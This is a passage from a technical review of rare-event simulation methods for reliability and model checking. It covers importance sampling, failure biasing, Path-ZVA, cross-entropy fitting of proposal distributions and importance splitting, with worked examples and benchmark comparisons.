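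which is also the growth factor in a worked example in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). With ρ = 1/4, A is 7/3, and after 20 steps the mean squared weight is about 23 million. In reinforcement learning, researchers meet this problem when they estimate one policy's average reward from runs of another. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that under mild assumptions the variance of the basic weighted estimator grows exponentially with the length of the runs.

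The swap avoids this in the corridor because only failing runs contribute to the estimate, and their weights are all equal. A step down and a later step up multiply the weight by 3 · 1/3 = 1, so detours don't change the weight. Other proposals lack this cancellation. If the robot moves up with probability 0.9 at every position, about 89 percent of runs fail, more than under the swap, but each extra pair of steps, one down and one up, multiplies the weight by (0.75/0.1) · (0.25/0.9) ≈ 2.08.

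With the limit of eleven steps, a failing run can contain at most one such pair, and the proposal needs only 71 runs for a relative error of 10 percent, compared with 433 for the swap. Without a time limit, the estimator's variance is infinite. Each extra pair of steps multiplies a run's probability under the original chain by 3/16 and its weight by 2.08, which multiplies the run's contribution to the second moment by 0.39. But the number of possible routes grows by a factor that approaches 3.62 per pair. The total contribution of the longer routes therefore grows by a factor of about 1.41 with each pair, and the sum diverges. The sum diverges whenever the proposal's constant probability of moving up exceeds about 0.85.

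Jégourel and colleagues therefore ask that a proposal make failures frequent and give the failing runs nearly the same relative probabilities as in the original system. The 0.9 proposal meets only the first condition. It produces too few of the failing runs with many detours, so those runs carry very large weights. The same problem arises outside toy examples. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012) describes a class of models in which a natural state-independent change has infinite variance, and uses a state-dependent one instead. An engineer may not notice the problem from the runs. Choi and Glynn warn that the sample variance can look reliable before the rare runs with huge weights have appeared.

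## Failure biasing in highly reliable systems

Failure biasing is a simple way to choose the proposal distribution when a system consists of components that rarely fail and are quickly repaired. The simulator raises the probability of component failures, so that several of them coincide more often. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's first use to E. E. Lewis and F. Böhm in 1984. *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues, 1992) reported that importance sampling speeds up such simulations by many orders of magnitude, but the theory that explains when failure biasing works came later.

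### Rare failures and fast repairs

Researchers model these systems with constant repair rates and with failure rates that are each a constant times a power of a small number ε. The simulator need not track how long the system stays in each state, because p depends only on the order of events. The probability that a particular event comes next is its rate divided by the sum of the rates of all possible events. While a repair is under way, the next event is therefore almost certainly a repair, and a failure has probability of order ε or smaller. (A quantity is of order εʳ if its ratio to εʳ tends to a positive constant as ε tends to 0.) When everything works, there is nothing to repair, so the next event is always a failure.

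If several components are down at once, the engineers need a rule for which one to repair first. This rule is the policy, and choosing it determines the induced Markov chain.

A run starts with all components working. It ends when the system fails or when all components work again, and p is the probability that it ends in system failure. Other quantities can be computed from p, such as the mean time to failure, which is the average duration of a run divided by p. If runs last 1,000 hours on average and p is 2×10⁻⁶, the mean time to failure is 500 million hours. Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama (2001), in *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems*, recommend estimating the average duration and p separately, with plain simulation for the duration and importance sampling for p.

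### Simple and balanced biasing

In a state where both failures and repairs are possible, simple failure biasing gives the failures a fixed total probability, such as 1/2, and the repairs the rest. Within each group, the events keep their original proportions. Balanced failure biasing gives the failures the same total but divides it equally among them. It also divides the probability equally in the fully working state, where only failures are possible. Nicola and colleagues warn that a total failure probability too close to 1 can increase the estimator's variance or make it infinite.

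The two rules can perform very differently. Suppose a data store keeps three copies of its data on three discs, and a controller rebuilds any failed disc. The store loses its data if all three discs fail, or if the controller fails while rebuilding a single disc. Each run starts just after the first disc fails. The next event is a second disc failure with probability ε, a controller failure with probability ε², and otherwise a repair. With two discs down, the third fails with probability ε, and otherwise a repair restores both. Any repair ends the run. The model omits controller failure when two discs are down because it would add only a term of order ε³ to the probability of data loss.

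The store can thus lose its data by two disc failures in a row or by one controller failure. Each route has probability ε², so p = 2ε². With a total failure probability of 1/2, the two rules treat the routes as follows:

| | Two more disc failures | Controller failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | ε² | ε² |
| Probability under simple biasing | about 1/4 | about ε/2 |
| Weight under simple biasing | about 4ε² | about 2ε |
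| Probability under balanced biasing | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Weight under balanced biasing | 8ε² | 4ε² |

As before, the relative variance of one run is w/p − 1. The two routes are equally likely under the original chain, so w is the plain average of their weights. For simple biasing this gives

w/p − 1 ≈ (2ε² + ε)/(2ε²) − 1 = 1/(2ε),

which grows without limit as ε falls. For balanced biasing, w is 6ε² and the relative variance is 6ε²/(2ε²) − 1 = 2, whatever the value of ε.

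With ε = 10⁻³, the relative variance per run is about 500,000 for plain simulation, 500 for simple biasing and 2 for balanced biasing. A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 50 million, 50,000 and 200 runs respectively. Simple biasing is a large improvement on plain simulation, but its errors are hard to notice. In about 61 percent of experiments with 1,000 runs, the controller never fails. The estimate is then close to ε², half the true value, but its estimated standard error is only 5 or 6 percent.

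### When the relative error stays bounded

The discs and the controller form an unbalanced system because their failure probabilities have different orders in ε. In a balanced system, all failure probabilities have the same order. Shahabuddin (1994) proved in *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* that simple biasing can fail to give bounded relative error in a large class of systems, while a modified rule, balanced biasing, gives it in general. As Nicola and colleagues present the result, simple biasing does give bounded relative error for balanced systems.

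The theorem assumes that repair rates are constant and that failure rates have the form described above. One failure may trigger others, with probabilities that are either constant or a constant times a power of ε. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that at least one repair is possible in every state except the fully working one.

This assumption is needed to bound the second moment. Under balanced biasing, each step that a failing run can take has a probability above some constant independent of ε. A run's weight is therefore at most its original probability times a constant raised to the number of steps. The most likely failing runs have probability and weight of order p, so they contribute order p² to the second moment. Other runs fail after detours. Because repairs cannot continue forever, each detour includes at least one extra failure, which multiplies the run's original probability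 by a factor of order ε. For small ε, the contributions of longer and longer detours therefore form a convergent series.

Reijsbergen and colleagues' experiments agree with the theorem. Their first test system has four components of each of two types, and it fails when all four of either type are down. With 10,000 runs of balanced biasing, the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval stayed at about 1.5 percent of the estimate as p fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹².

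The second moment also gives a necessary condition for other proposals. Each failing run ω contributes P(ω)²/P′(ω) to it, and no contribution is negative, so bounded relative error requires P′(ω) to be at least of order P(ω)²/p². If P(ω) is of order p, then P′(ω) must not tend to 0. Simple biasing violates this condition because it gives the controller failure probability ε/2. If P(ω) is of order εp, then P′(ω) need only be of order ε². The condition is not sufficient, because infinitely many small contributions can have a large sum.

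*General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations* (Nakayama, 1996) proved a condition that any importance sampling scheme must meet to have bounded relative error. It also proved a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a class of schemes that included every failure biasing method then known. Nicola and colleagues consider these conditions hard to check except in very simple cases. L'Ecuyer and colleagues later found a condition that an engineer can check from the model's parameters. It applies to a widely used class of schemes and also covers higher moments of the weighted result.

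### High-probability cycles

Some repair rules violate the assumption that a repair is always possible. Under deferred repair, for example, repairs start only after a minimum number of components have failed. Group repair, which fixes all failed components of a type at once, does not by itself violate the assumption, since a repair is still possible whenever a component has failed.

Reijsbergen and colleagues study a system that combines the two. It has five components of type A and two of type B, and it fails when all components of either type are down. One component of each type is active and the others are spares. The active B component fails at rate ε and the active A component at rate ε/50. Repair of type A components starts only when two have failed, and fixes all the failed ones together.

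After one A failure, no repair starts. The next event is a B failure with probability 50/51, and a repair of B almost always follows, which returns the system to the same state. This is a high-probability cycle, a loop whose probability does not tend to 0 as ε does. The system repeats this cycle about 50 times on average before a second A component fails. Each time, there is a probability of about ε that a second B component fails before the first is repaired. Together, these chances account for about half of p, which is approximately 1.96ε.

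Balanced biasing gives the loop a probability of only 1/4, since the B failure and its repair each get 1/2. Each time around, the run's original probability is multiplied by about 0.98 and its weight by about 0.98/0.25 = 3.92. The run's contribution to the second moment therefore grows by a factor of about 3.84 per loop, and the variance is infinite. *Fast Simulation of Markov Chains with Small Transition Probabilities* (Juneja and Shahabuddin, 2001) showed that many common systems have such cycles and that the schemes of the time could give infinite variance for them.

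The problem is not visible in the reported margin of error. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 runs, balanced biasing estimated p as 1.14×10⁻⁷ with a reported margin of 7 percent, but the true value is about 1.96×10⁻⁷. In the same experiment, Juneja and Shahabuddin's own scheme, which reduces the biasing after a high-probability step, gave 1.92×10⁻⁷ with a margin of 23.5 percent, an interval that contains the true value.

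The right setting for that scheme's reduced failure probability depends on how hard it is to leave the cycle. In a variant where the spare A components fail at rate ε², the probability of leaving the cycle falls as ε falls. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the true value was about 5×10⁻⁶. Balanced biasing underestimated it by a factor of about 12,000, and Juneja and Shahabuddin's scheme underestimated it by a factor of about 140.

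### Path-ZVA

Both forms of failure biasing treat a failure as progress even if it does not bring the system closer to breaking down. Juan Carrasco's failure-distance methods instead favour failures that reduce the number of further component failures needed to bring down the system. They compute this number from the minimal sets of components whose failure brings down the system, and Nicola and colleagues note that finding all these sets is NP-hard. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2011), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, approximated the zero-variance chain directly and proved bounded relative error under mild conditions. They used the structure of multicomponent systems to approximate the distance to failure. Path-ZVA (path-based zero-variance approximation) computes this distance from the model's Markov chain.

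This method defines the length of a path as the power of ε in its probability. The distance d from a state to system failure is the length of the shortest path, which is also the most likely one as ε tends to 0. As in the previous section, the method weights each transition probability by v(s′), an approximation of μ(s′). One version, ZVA-d̄, uses v = εᵈ. Another, ZVA-Δ, uses the sum of the probabilities of all shortest paths, which takes more computation but is more accurate.

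In the disc example, v is ε with two discs down, 1 after data loss and 0 after a repair. With one disc down, a second disc failure gets the value ε · ε and a controller failure gets ε² · 1, so each has probability 1/2 under the proposal. With two discs down, the third always fails under the proposal. Every run ends in data loss with weight 2ε², which is exactly p, so the variance is zero. In larger systems, some failing runs do not follow shortest paths, and a small variance remains.

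The program finds these values before the simulation starts. It uses a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to explore states in order of their distance from the initial state, and it stops once it has covered every state no farther away than system failure. If it reaches a high-probability cycle, it solves a system of linear equations for the probability of each exit from the cycle and replaces the cycle's transitions with these probabilities. In the deferred-repair system with ε = 0.01, the chain leaves the cycle through a second A failure about 66 percent of the time and through system failure about 33 percent of the time.

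The program then works backwards from system failure to compute v. It treats the states just outside the explored set as if they led straight to failure, which avoids exploring further. If a simulated run leaves the explored set, the simulator goes back to the original probabilities for the rest of the run.

Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that ZVA-d̄ has bounded relative error and that the relative error of ZVA-Δ tends to 0 as ε does. In the deferred-repair experiment at ε = 10⁻⁷, ZVA-Δ gave an estimate of 1.961×10⁻⁷ with a margin that rounded to 0.00 percent. The proofs require the explored set to be finite, and the method is practical only if that set is small.

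A real model has fixed rates and no ε, so the program takes a value of ε from the user and gives each transition the smallest power for which the remaining factor is greater than ε. Extreme values of ε work badly. If ε is so small that every power is 0, the whole model counts as one high-probability cycle, and the program tries to solve it numerically. If ε is just below 1 and the powers are very large, the simulation concentrates on the single most likely path and neglects others that are almost as likely.

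### How Path-ZVA performed

One benchmark compares four repair policies for a database with two processors, two pairs of controllers and six clusters of six discs. Discs take much longer to repair than the other components. With ε = 0.01, the failure probability was about 1.8×10⁻⁵ when each type of component had its own repairer, and almost the same when a single repairer gave priority to processors. It was about 1.4×10⁻⁴ when the single repairer gave priority to discs, because a second processor or controller could then fail while the repairer was busy with a disc.

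The model checker PRISM computed these three values numerically, without simulation, typically within a second. The fourth policy, a single repairer who works in order of arrival, is harder because the state has to include the order of the failures, which increases the number of states from 421,875 to about 2.1 billion. Path-ZVA examined only about 5,000 of them before simulating and estimated p as 1.30×10⁻⁴, with a margin of 6 percent.

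The comparison with PRISM also gives a reason for caution, because two of Path-ZVA's estimates for the policy with separate repairers were about four standard errors too low. Path-ZVA gave 3.00×10⁻³ ± 6.8 percent at ε = 0.1, against PRISM's 3.44×10⁻³, and 1.80×10⁻⁴ ± 1.7 percent at ε = 0.03, against PRISM's 1.86×10⁻⁴. A likely cause is that failing runs outside the explored set matter more when ε is large, and the simulator rarely produces them once it returns to the original probabilities. The proofs do not rule this out, because they concern the limit as ε tends to 0.

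Two further benchmarks, a fault-tolerant database and a fault-tolerant control system, come from Carrasco's work. The quantity here is the long-run share of time that the system is down, about 1.8×10⁻⁸ for the database and 2.7×10⁻¹⁰ for the control system. Each of Reijsbergen and colleagues' simulations took about two minutes:

| Method | Database: runs | Database: 95 percent margin | Control system: runs | Control system: 95 percent margin |
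|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 32.2 million | 8.1 percent | 20.8 million | 50.7 percent |
| Balanced biasing | 27,396 | 14.9 percent | 3,008 | 77.8 percent |
| ZVA-Δ | 2.7 million | 0.19 percent | 0.9 million | 0.38 percent |
| Carrasco's method | 3.0 million | 0.23 percent | 1.2 million | 0.15 percent |

Balanced biasing did worse than plain simulation for the same computing time, despite its bounded relative error. Under plain simulation, a run usually ends after one failure and one repair. Balanced biasing makes half of all events failures, so a run takes far longer to return to the fully working state, and the simulator completed at most about a thousandth as many runs. For the control system, ZVA-Δ also needed eight minutes of preparation. Carrasco's figures come from his 2006 paper, which used different hardware and simulations of up to five minutes, so they allow only a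 rough comparison.

### Redundancy and the group-repair benchmark

These methods work best when a system is reliable because its individual components are reliable. Engineers can also build a reliable system from many mediocre components, so that it fails only when a large number are down. Path-ZVA then has to explore many more states, and paths slightly longer than the shortest can be so numerous that they account for most of p. Failure biasing also works less well, because runs that end in failure are long and their weights vary widely. Nicola and colleagues report that balanced biasing was worse than plain simulation for a 20-node network whose components fail every 13 to 40 hours on average and take at most an hour to repair. For a computer system with little redundancy, it had reduced the variance by a factor of 167.

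Balanced likelihood ratio methods, which Christos Alexopoulos and Bruce Shultes developed, deal with this by choosing the new probabilities so that each repair cancels the factor that an earlier failure contributed to the weight, as happens in the swapped corridor. The weight of a complete run then never exceeds 1, so w ≤ 1 and the variance is never larger than in plain simulation. On another version of the network, these methods improved on balanced biasing by orders of magnitude.

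A smaller test case with high redundancy comes from Ad Ridder's work on the cross-entropy method, and Jegourel and colleagues used it to test importance splitting. The system has three types of component, with n = 4 of each. Components fail independently, at a different rate for each type, and all repairs have the same rate. Type 1 has the highest repair priority, followed by type 2 and then type 3. A repair of type 1 or type 2 fixes all failed components of that type, while a repair of type 3 fixes only one. The system fails only when all twelve components are down.

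The numbers of failed components determine the state, so there are 5³ = 125 states, and numerical model checking gives p = 1.177×10⁻⁷. Plain simulation would need about 850 million runs for a relative error of 10 percent. Jegourel and colleagues call the system "unbalanced" because of its group repair, but in the reliability literature the word refers to failures of different orders. A repair is possible whenever a component is down, so the system has no high-probability cycle and meets the decisive assumption of Shahabuddin's theorem. But eleven more failures have to follow the first, and even if failures have a total probability of 1/2 at every step, the chance that all eleven occur without a repair in between is only 1 in 2,048.

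## Learning the change of probabilities by cross-entropy

In the twelve-component benchmark, simulations reach system failure often only if component failures get far more than half of the probability at each step. An engineer could search for good values by hand, whereas the cross-entropy method fits the proposal to failing runs that the simulator has already produced. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, dates the method to Reuven Rubinstein's 1999 work. Ad Ridder applied it to reliability models using a separate parameter for every transition. The 2012 method of Jégourel and colleagues needs only one parameter for each command in the model's description.

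### One multiplier per command

A guarded command consists of a guard (the condition under which the command is available), a rate that may depend on the state, and an action that changes the state. In a repair model, one command might be "if fewer than four components of type 1 are down, another one fails, at rate ε² times the number still working". This single command describes transitions from many states.

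Let Kₖ(s) be the rate of command k in state s, or 0 if the command is unavailable there. The proposal multiplies each rate by a positive number λₖ, so it chooses command k with probability

λₖKₖ(s) / [λ₁K₁(s) + … + λₙKₙ(s)].

If every multiplier is 1, the proposal is the original chain. The multipliers are positive, so the proposal keeps every transition and meets the support condition. Multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the proposal, so a model with n commands has n − 1 free parameters, however many states it has.

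The corridor has two commands, "up" with rate 1/4 and "down" with rate 3/4. Multipliers of 3 and 1/3 give the swapped chain.

### Fitting the multipliers to failing runs

The zero-variance chain generates each failing run ω with probability P(ω)/p. The method looks for the multipliers whose distribution P_λ is closest to this one, and measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(λ) = Σ (P(ω)/p) · ln[(P(ω)/p) / P_λ(ω)],

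where the sum runs over all failing runs. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It becomes large if the proposal gives likely failing runs too little probability, and infinite if it excludes one of them.

The logarithm splits into two terms, and only −ln P_λ(ω) depends on the multipliers. The factor 1/p is a constant. Minimising D is therefore the same as maximising

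Σ P(ω) · ln P_λ(ω)

over the failing runs, which does not require knowing p. The simulator can estimate this sum from N runs of any proposal that meets the support condition, by averaging XᵢWᵢ · ln P_λ(ωᵢ). Maximising the average is a maximum-likelihood fit in which each failing run counts in proportion to its weight.

Minimising the variance would be more direct, but Kroese and colleagues note that this is generally hard, while minimising the divergence has an explicit solution in some important cases. The corridor is one of them. The constant probability of moving up that minimises the divergence is the share of upward steps in failing runs. These runs have 12.5 steps up and 3.5 steps down on average, so the share is 0.78. This proposal needs about 50 runs for a relative error of 10 percent, like the swap. The constant probability with the smallest variance is about 0.77 and needs 47 runs,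 so minimising the divergence instead adds only about three runs here.

### The iterative update

Most models have no explicit solution, because the probability of each command depends on all the multipliers. Setting the derivative with respect to λₖ to zero gives an equation with multipliers on both sides. Jégourel and colleagues put the current multipliers on the right-hand side and use the result as the new value:

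new λₖ = Σᵢ XᵢWᵢuᵢ(k) / Σᵢ XᵢWᵢeᵢ(k).

Both sums run over a batch of N runs that the simulator generated with the current multipliers:

- Xᵢ is again 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, so only failing runs count.
- Wᵢ is the weight of run i under the current proposal.
- uᵢ(k) is the number of times run i used command k.
- eᵢ(k) is the sum of Kₖ(s) / [λ₁K₁(s) + … + λₙKₙ(s)] over the states s from which run i took a step.

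Multiplying eᵢ(k) by the current λₖ gives the expected number of times the current proposal would choose command k in those states. The update therefore multiplies λₖ by the ratio of actual to expected uses in the failing runs. If those runs used a repair command half as often as expected, the update halves its λₖ. The updates stop changing the λₖ when actual and expected uses are equal for every command.

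In the corridor, both commands have the same rates at every position, so a single update reaches the optimum apart from sampling error. Other models need several batches. Once the multipliers settle, the engineer estimates p from a larger final set of runs.

A command that no failing run in the batch used would get a multiplier of 0 and never occur again. This is harmless if no failing run can use the command, but otherwise it violates the support condition. Jégourel and colleagues halve the multiplier of such a command instead. They also rescale all the multipliers after each iteration to keep their sum constant.

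### What is proved about the optimum

Jégourel and colleagues prove that the objective has a unique optimum, up to multiplying all the multipliers by a constant. The log-probability of each step is concave in the logarithms of the multipliers, because it is a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The objective is a sum of these log-probabilities with positive weights, so it is also concave, and the search can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

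They prove that if the iteration converges, it converges to the optimum, but they do not prove that it converges. The inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that no update could make the objective worse if the simulator kept reusing one batch with its original weights. But the method draws a new batch each time, and a batch may lack an important kind of failing run.

### Finding the first failures

If no run in the first batch fails, both sums in the update are 0, so the update gives no new multipliers. Jégourel and colleagues suggest trying random multipliers with small batches until a run fails, or reusing multipliers from a similar model. The engineer can also raise the multipliers of commands with low rates, as in failure biasing, but a failure that involves no low-rate command can still be rare if it requires an unlikely order of ordinary events.

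*Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2016) points out that good multipliers need not be rare even when failures are. It suggests starting instead with a uniform choice among the transitions available in each state. In the corridor, the robot then moves up or down, each with probability 1/2, and one run in ten fails. A batch of 1,000 runs contains about 100 failures on average, compared with 0.03 under the original probabilities.

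A third remedy from Kroese and colleagues is to approach the rare event in stages, which requires a number that measures how close each run came to it. In their example, a project has ten activities whose durations are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the rare event is that the longest chain of dependent activities takes more than 20 time units. The program simulates the project 100,000 times, sets a threshold at the duration that the slowest tenth of runs exceed, fits the proposal to those runs, and repeats the process with the new proposal. The threshold rose from 7.05 to 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and finally 20. One million runs of the last proposal gave an estimate of 1.72×10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 2 percent, compared with 60 percent for the same number of runs of plain simulation.

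### Experiments with repairs and chemical reactions

The repair model in the 2012 paper has six types of component, with 5, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 components respectively. The failure rates range from 0.001 to 0.005 and the repair rates from 1 to 2. The system fails if all components of any one type are down before it returns to its fully working state. The model has 40,320 states but only twelve commands, one for failure and one for repair of each type.

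Jégourel and colleagues used about 20 iterations of 10,000 runs each. The estimates after the first two averaged 1.7 percent below the exact value from PRISM. The variance was more than 100,000 times smaller than in plain simulation.

The fitted multipliers reduced repairs, as expected, but the halving rule had a weakness. The repair multipliers for four of the six types became so small that those repairs no longer occurred in the batches, and the rule then halved them at every iteration, driving them towards 0. A proposal that almost never repairs these components misses some failing runs and tends to give estimates that are too low. An error of 1.7 percent could also be due to chance.

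The second experiment simulates a chemical system in which A and B combine to form C, C decays to D, and D decays to E. Three commands describe these reactions. The system starts with 1,000 molecules each of A and B and none of C, D or E. In the rare events, the number of C molecules reaches a threshold between 970 and 995, or the number of D molecules reaches a threshold between 460 and 485.

Random multipliers produced at least one run that reached the threshold within ten batches of 1,000. Twenty more iterations of 1,000 runs each then fitted the multipliers. For 470 molecules of D, Jégourel and colleagues estimate that the variance fell by a factor of about 10 million. The number of runs that reached the threshold sometimes decreased as the proposal improved, because the method is designed to produce runs typical of the rare event rather than a high success rate. Later iterations showed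 that the first multipliers' apparent very low variance was an error.

The factor of 10 million depends on the sample variance, which can be badly wrong, as Jégourel and colleagues acknowledge. Legay and colleagues call the model intractable for numerical analysis and report that independent simulations confirmed the probabilities. However, the 2012 paper's count of about 10¹⁵ states includes every combination of five numbers up to 1,000. The system can reach only about 168 million of these states, because the numbers of A and B are always equal and the numbers of A, C, D and E always add up to 1,000. It also never returns to an earlier state. An exact calculation should therefore be feasible on a current computer and would be a stronger check than the simulations.

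*Rare-event verification for stochastic hybrid systems* (2012) applied the cross-entropy method to systems modelled as Stateflow/Simulink diagrams, which suggests that the approach does not depend on guarded commands.

### Why the best multipliers can still be poor

The unique optimum is only the best proposal that the chosen commands allow. With two commands, the probability of moving up in the corridor must be the same at every position. The zero-variance chain always moves up from position 1 but not from the positions above it, so no constant probability can match it. Even with the best constant probability, more than a quarter of the runs end at the dock.

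The engineer can fix this by rewriting the model so that position 1 has its own "up" and "down" commands. The original chain stays the same, but the cross-entropy optimum now gives "up" probability 1 at position 1 and 0.76 elsewhere. The number of runs needed for a relative error of 10 percent falls from about 50 to 4. Equivalent descriptions of a system can thus yield proposals of very different quality. Jégourel and colleagues note that people usually write a model to be compact, without importance sampling in mind.

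Their slides for the conference talk show the same effect in the twelve-component benchmark, whose exact failure probability is 1.177×10⁻⁷:

| Commands in the model | Estimate | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.981×10⁻⁷ | ± 0.25×10⁻⁷ |
| 9 | 1.170×10⁻⁷ | ± 0.10×10⁻⁷ |

Both intervals contain the exact value, but the interval obtained with six commands is 2.5 times as wide as the one obtained with nine. If both experiments used the same number of runs, the experiment with six commands would need about six times as many runs to reach the same precision as the one with nine.

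A chain with one parameter for every transition can match the zero-variance chain whenever the ideal change depends only on the current state. But fitting more parameters requires more failing runs. Kroese and colleagues show this with 80 independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1. The probability that at least 48 are "yes" is about 8.1×10⁻²⁸. They gave each variable its own parameter, although the optimum is about 0.6 for all of them. Fitting in stages with 50,000 draws left the parameters scattered around this value, and a typical estimate was 3×10⁻²⁸. When they instead fitted the parameters to 10,000 draws taken approximately from the zero-variance distribution, a typical estimate was 7.96×10⁻²⁸. Sharing one parameter across all the variables would have avoided most of the scatter.

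The property can also make the zero-variance distribution unattainable. If the property has a time limit, fixed multipliers cannot adjust to the number of steps left, however finely the engineer divides the positions. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2016), in *Command-based importance sampling for statistical model checking*, extend the 2012 work by relating the existence of optimal proposals to the logical property and examining how the choice of commands affects this relation. They also add algorithms for constructing the initial proposal. They still treat error bounds as an open problem, and draw only qualitative conclusions from the fitted proposal about how far to trust the estimate.

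## How importance splitting reaches rare failures in stages

Importance splitting doesn't change the system's probabilities. The program stops simulated runs that have come part of the way to failure, copies them, and lets the copies continue independently. Like importance sampling, the method comes from early simulations of particles passing through shields. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote a 1951 description by Herman Kahn and T. E. Harris, in which the program splits a particle in two whenever the particle enters a more important region and gives each part half the weight.

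### A rare event as a product of likelier ones

An importance function gives each state a number, which should be higher the closer the state is to failure. In the corridor it can simply be the robot's position, while other models need more thought. The engineer then chooses m increasing thresholds, or levels, the last of which is failure itself. A run that fails must have reached all of them, so

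p = γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γₘ,

where γₖ is the probability of reaching level k given that the run has reached level k − 1.

The corridor can have one level at each position from 2 to 10, which makes nine stages. From position i, the robot reaches position i + 1 before the dock with probability h(i)/h(i+1) = (3ⁱ − 1)/(3ⁱ⁺¹ − 1). This is 0.25 from position 1, 0.308 from position 2, 0.325 from position 3, and close to 1/3 from every position above that. None of the nine events is rare, but the product of their probabilities is 1/29,524.

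### The fixed-level algorithm

With fixed levels, the program estimates one factor at a time:

1. It starts N runs from the initial state and stops each one when it reaches the first level or can no longer fail.
2. It divides the number of runs that reached the level by N, which gives the estimate γ̂₁.
3. It saves the states of these survivors, discards the other runs, and replaces each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. There are now N runs at the first level.
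4. It continues all N runs with new random numbers until they reach the second level or can no longer fail, and repeats the procedure up to the last level.
5. It multiplies the m estimates to get p̂.

If no run reaches the next level, the estimate is 0. In the corridor with N = 1,000, about 250 runs reach position 2 in the first stage. The second stage starts 1,000 runs from position 2, and about 308 of them reach position 3.

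*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives a short proof that p̂ is unbiased. The reason is easy to see in the corridor, where all runs of a stage start from the same position, so the expected value of γ̂ₖ is γₖ whatever happened in the earlier stages.

The program can also split every survivor into the same number of runs, c, and let the total vary. In the corridor, c = 3 keeps the total roughly constant because about one run in three reaches the next position. If 1,000 runs start at position 1, about 222 reach the ledge on average. With c = 2 only about 9 do, and with c = 4 about 2,220 do, but this takes much more computation. Glasserman and colleagues prove that 1/γ is asymptotically the best choice of c in settings like this one. But engineers rarely know γ, and a wrong choice makes the runs die out or multiply too quickly. L'Ecuyer and colleagues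 therefore usually prefer to fix the number of runs per stage, which is called fixed effort.

Fixed effort needs more memory. The number of copies to make isn't known until the stage is over, so the program has to save the state of every run that reached the level. With a constant c, it can finish one run and all its copies before it starts the next, so it saves at most one state per level at a time.

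### Why equal probabilities are best

Each stage is a plain simulation of a fairly likely event, so the relative variance of γ̂ₖ is (1 − γₖ)/(Nγₖ). If the stages are independent and N is large, the relative variances of the factors approximately add up:

relative variance of p̂ ≈ (1/N) · Σ (1 − γₖ)/γₖ.

For the corridor, the terms of the sum are 3, 2.25, 2.08 and six values close to 2, for a total of 19.4. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative variance is 0.0194 and the relative error is about 14 percent. This takes 9,000 runs, compared with about 1.5 million for plain simulation. The reduction in steps is smaller, from about 3 million to about 55,000, because runs that start at higher positions take longer. A run from position 9 takes 11 steps on average, and most of those steps are spent returning to the dock.

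The relative error rises slowly as the corridor grows, so splitting does not have bounded relative error here. With the ledge at position 20, p is about 59,000 times smaller, and 1,000 runs per stage give a relative error of 20 percent instead of 14. To keep the relative error constant, N has to grow in proportion to the number of stages, so the total number of runs grows as the square of ln(1/p).

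The variance is smallest when the levels are placed so that every γₖ equals the m-th root of p. This follows from the formula because the sum equals Σ 1/γₖ minus m, and the product of the 1/γₖ is always 1/p. Positive numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and there are two stages. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 198. With 0.1 and 0.001, it is 1,008, so the same precision takes about five times as many runs.

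More levels reduce the variance for a given N, but each level adds another N runs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues balance these effects in a rough calculation and get a stage probability of e⁻² ≈ 0.135. They leave out the factor 1 − γ, which would raise the result to about 0.20. If all stages have the same probability, any value between 0.1 and 1/3 keeps the total number of runs at most about 10 percent above the minimum, but at 0.01 the total is three times the minimum.

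### Levels chosen during the simulation

Engineers seldom know the stage probabilities in advance, and levels at equal distances can have very unequal ones. The adaptive algorithm of Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, uses the runs themselves to place the levels:

1. The program simulates N runs until each has failed or can no longer fail, and records the highest importance that each one reached.
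2. It sorts the runs by this score, keeps the best K, and sets the level at the highest score among the discarded runs.
3. It replaces each discarded run with a new one that starts from the level, and simulates the new runs to the end.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches failure.

Each level is a quantile of the observed scores, so the probability of passing each stage is about K/N. The estimate is K/N raised to the power of the number of levels below failure, times the share of runs in the last batch that fail. In the process that Cérou and Guyader study, each level contains only one state. When a level contains several, the program can copy a randomly chosen surviving run up to the point where it reached the level.

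They prove that for large N the variance is the same as with equally likely fixed levels. Their test case is similar to the corridor but continuous. A particle drifts downwards from height 1, and the rare event is that it reaches height 12 before height 0. The exact probability is 2.4×10⁻¹⁰, and an estimate from 20,000 runs was within about 5 percent of it. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) extends the result to random vectors with many components, where the program generates new samples by random moves that never leave the current level.

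These proofs assume that scores vary continuously. Corridor scores are whole numbers, so the program cannot keep exactly the best tenth of the first batch, because about 25 percent of the runs reach position 2 and about 8 percent reach position 3. The adaptive estimate also has a small bias of order 1/N.

A more practical drawback is that the program must store whole runs, because it selects the restart points only afterwards. In *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) therefore recommend using the adaptive algorithm only to find good levels and making the final estimate with the fixed-level algorithm, which stores only states.

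### RESTART

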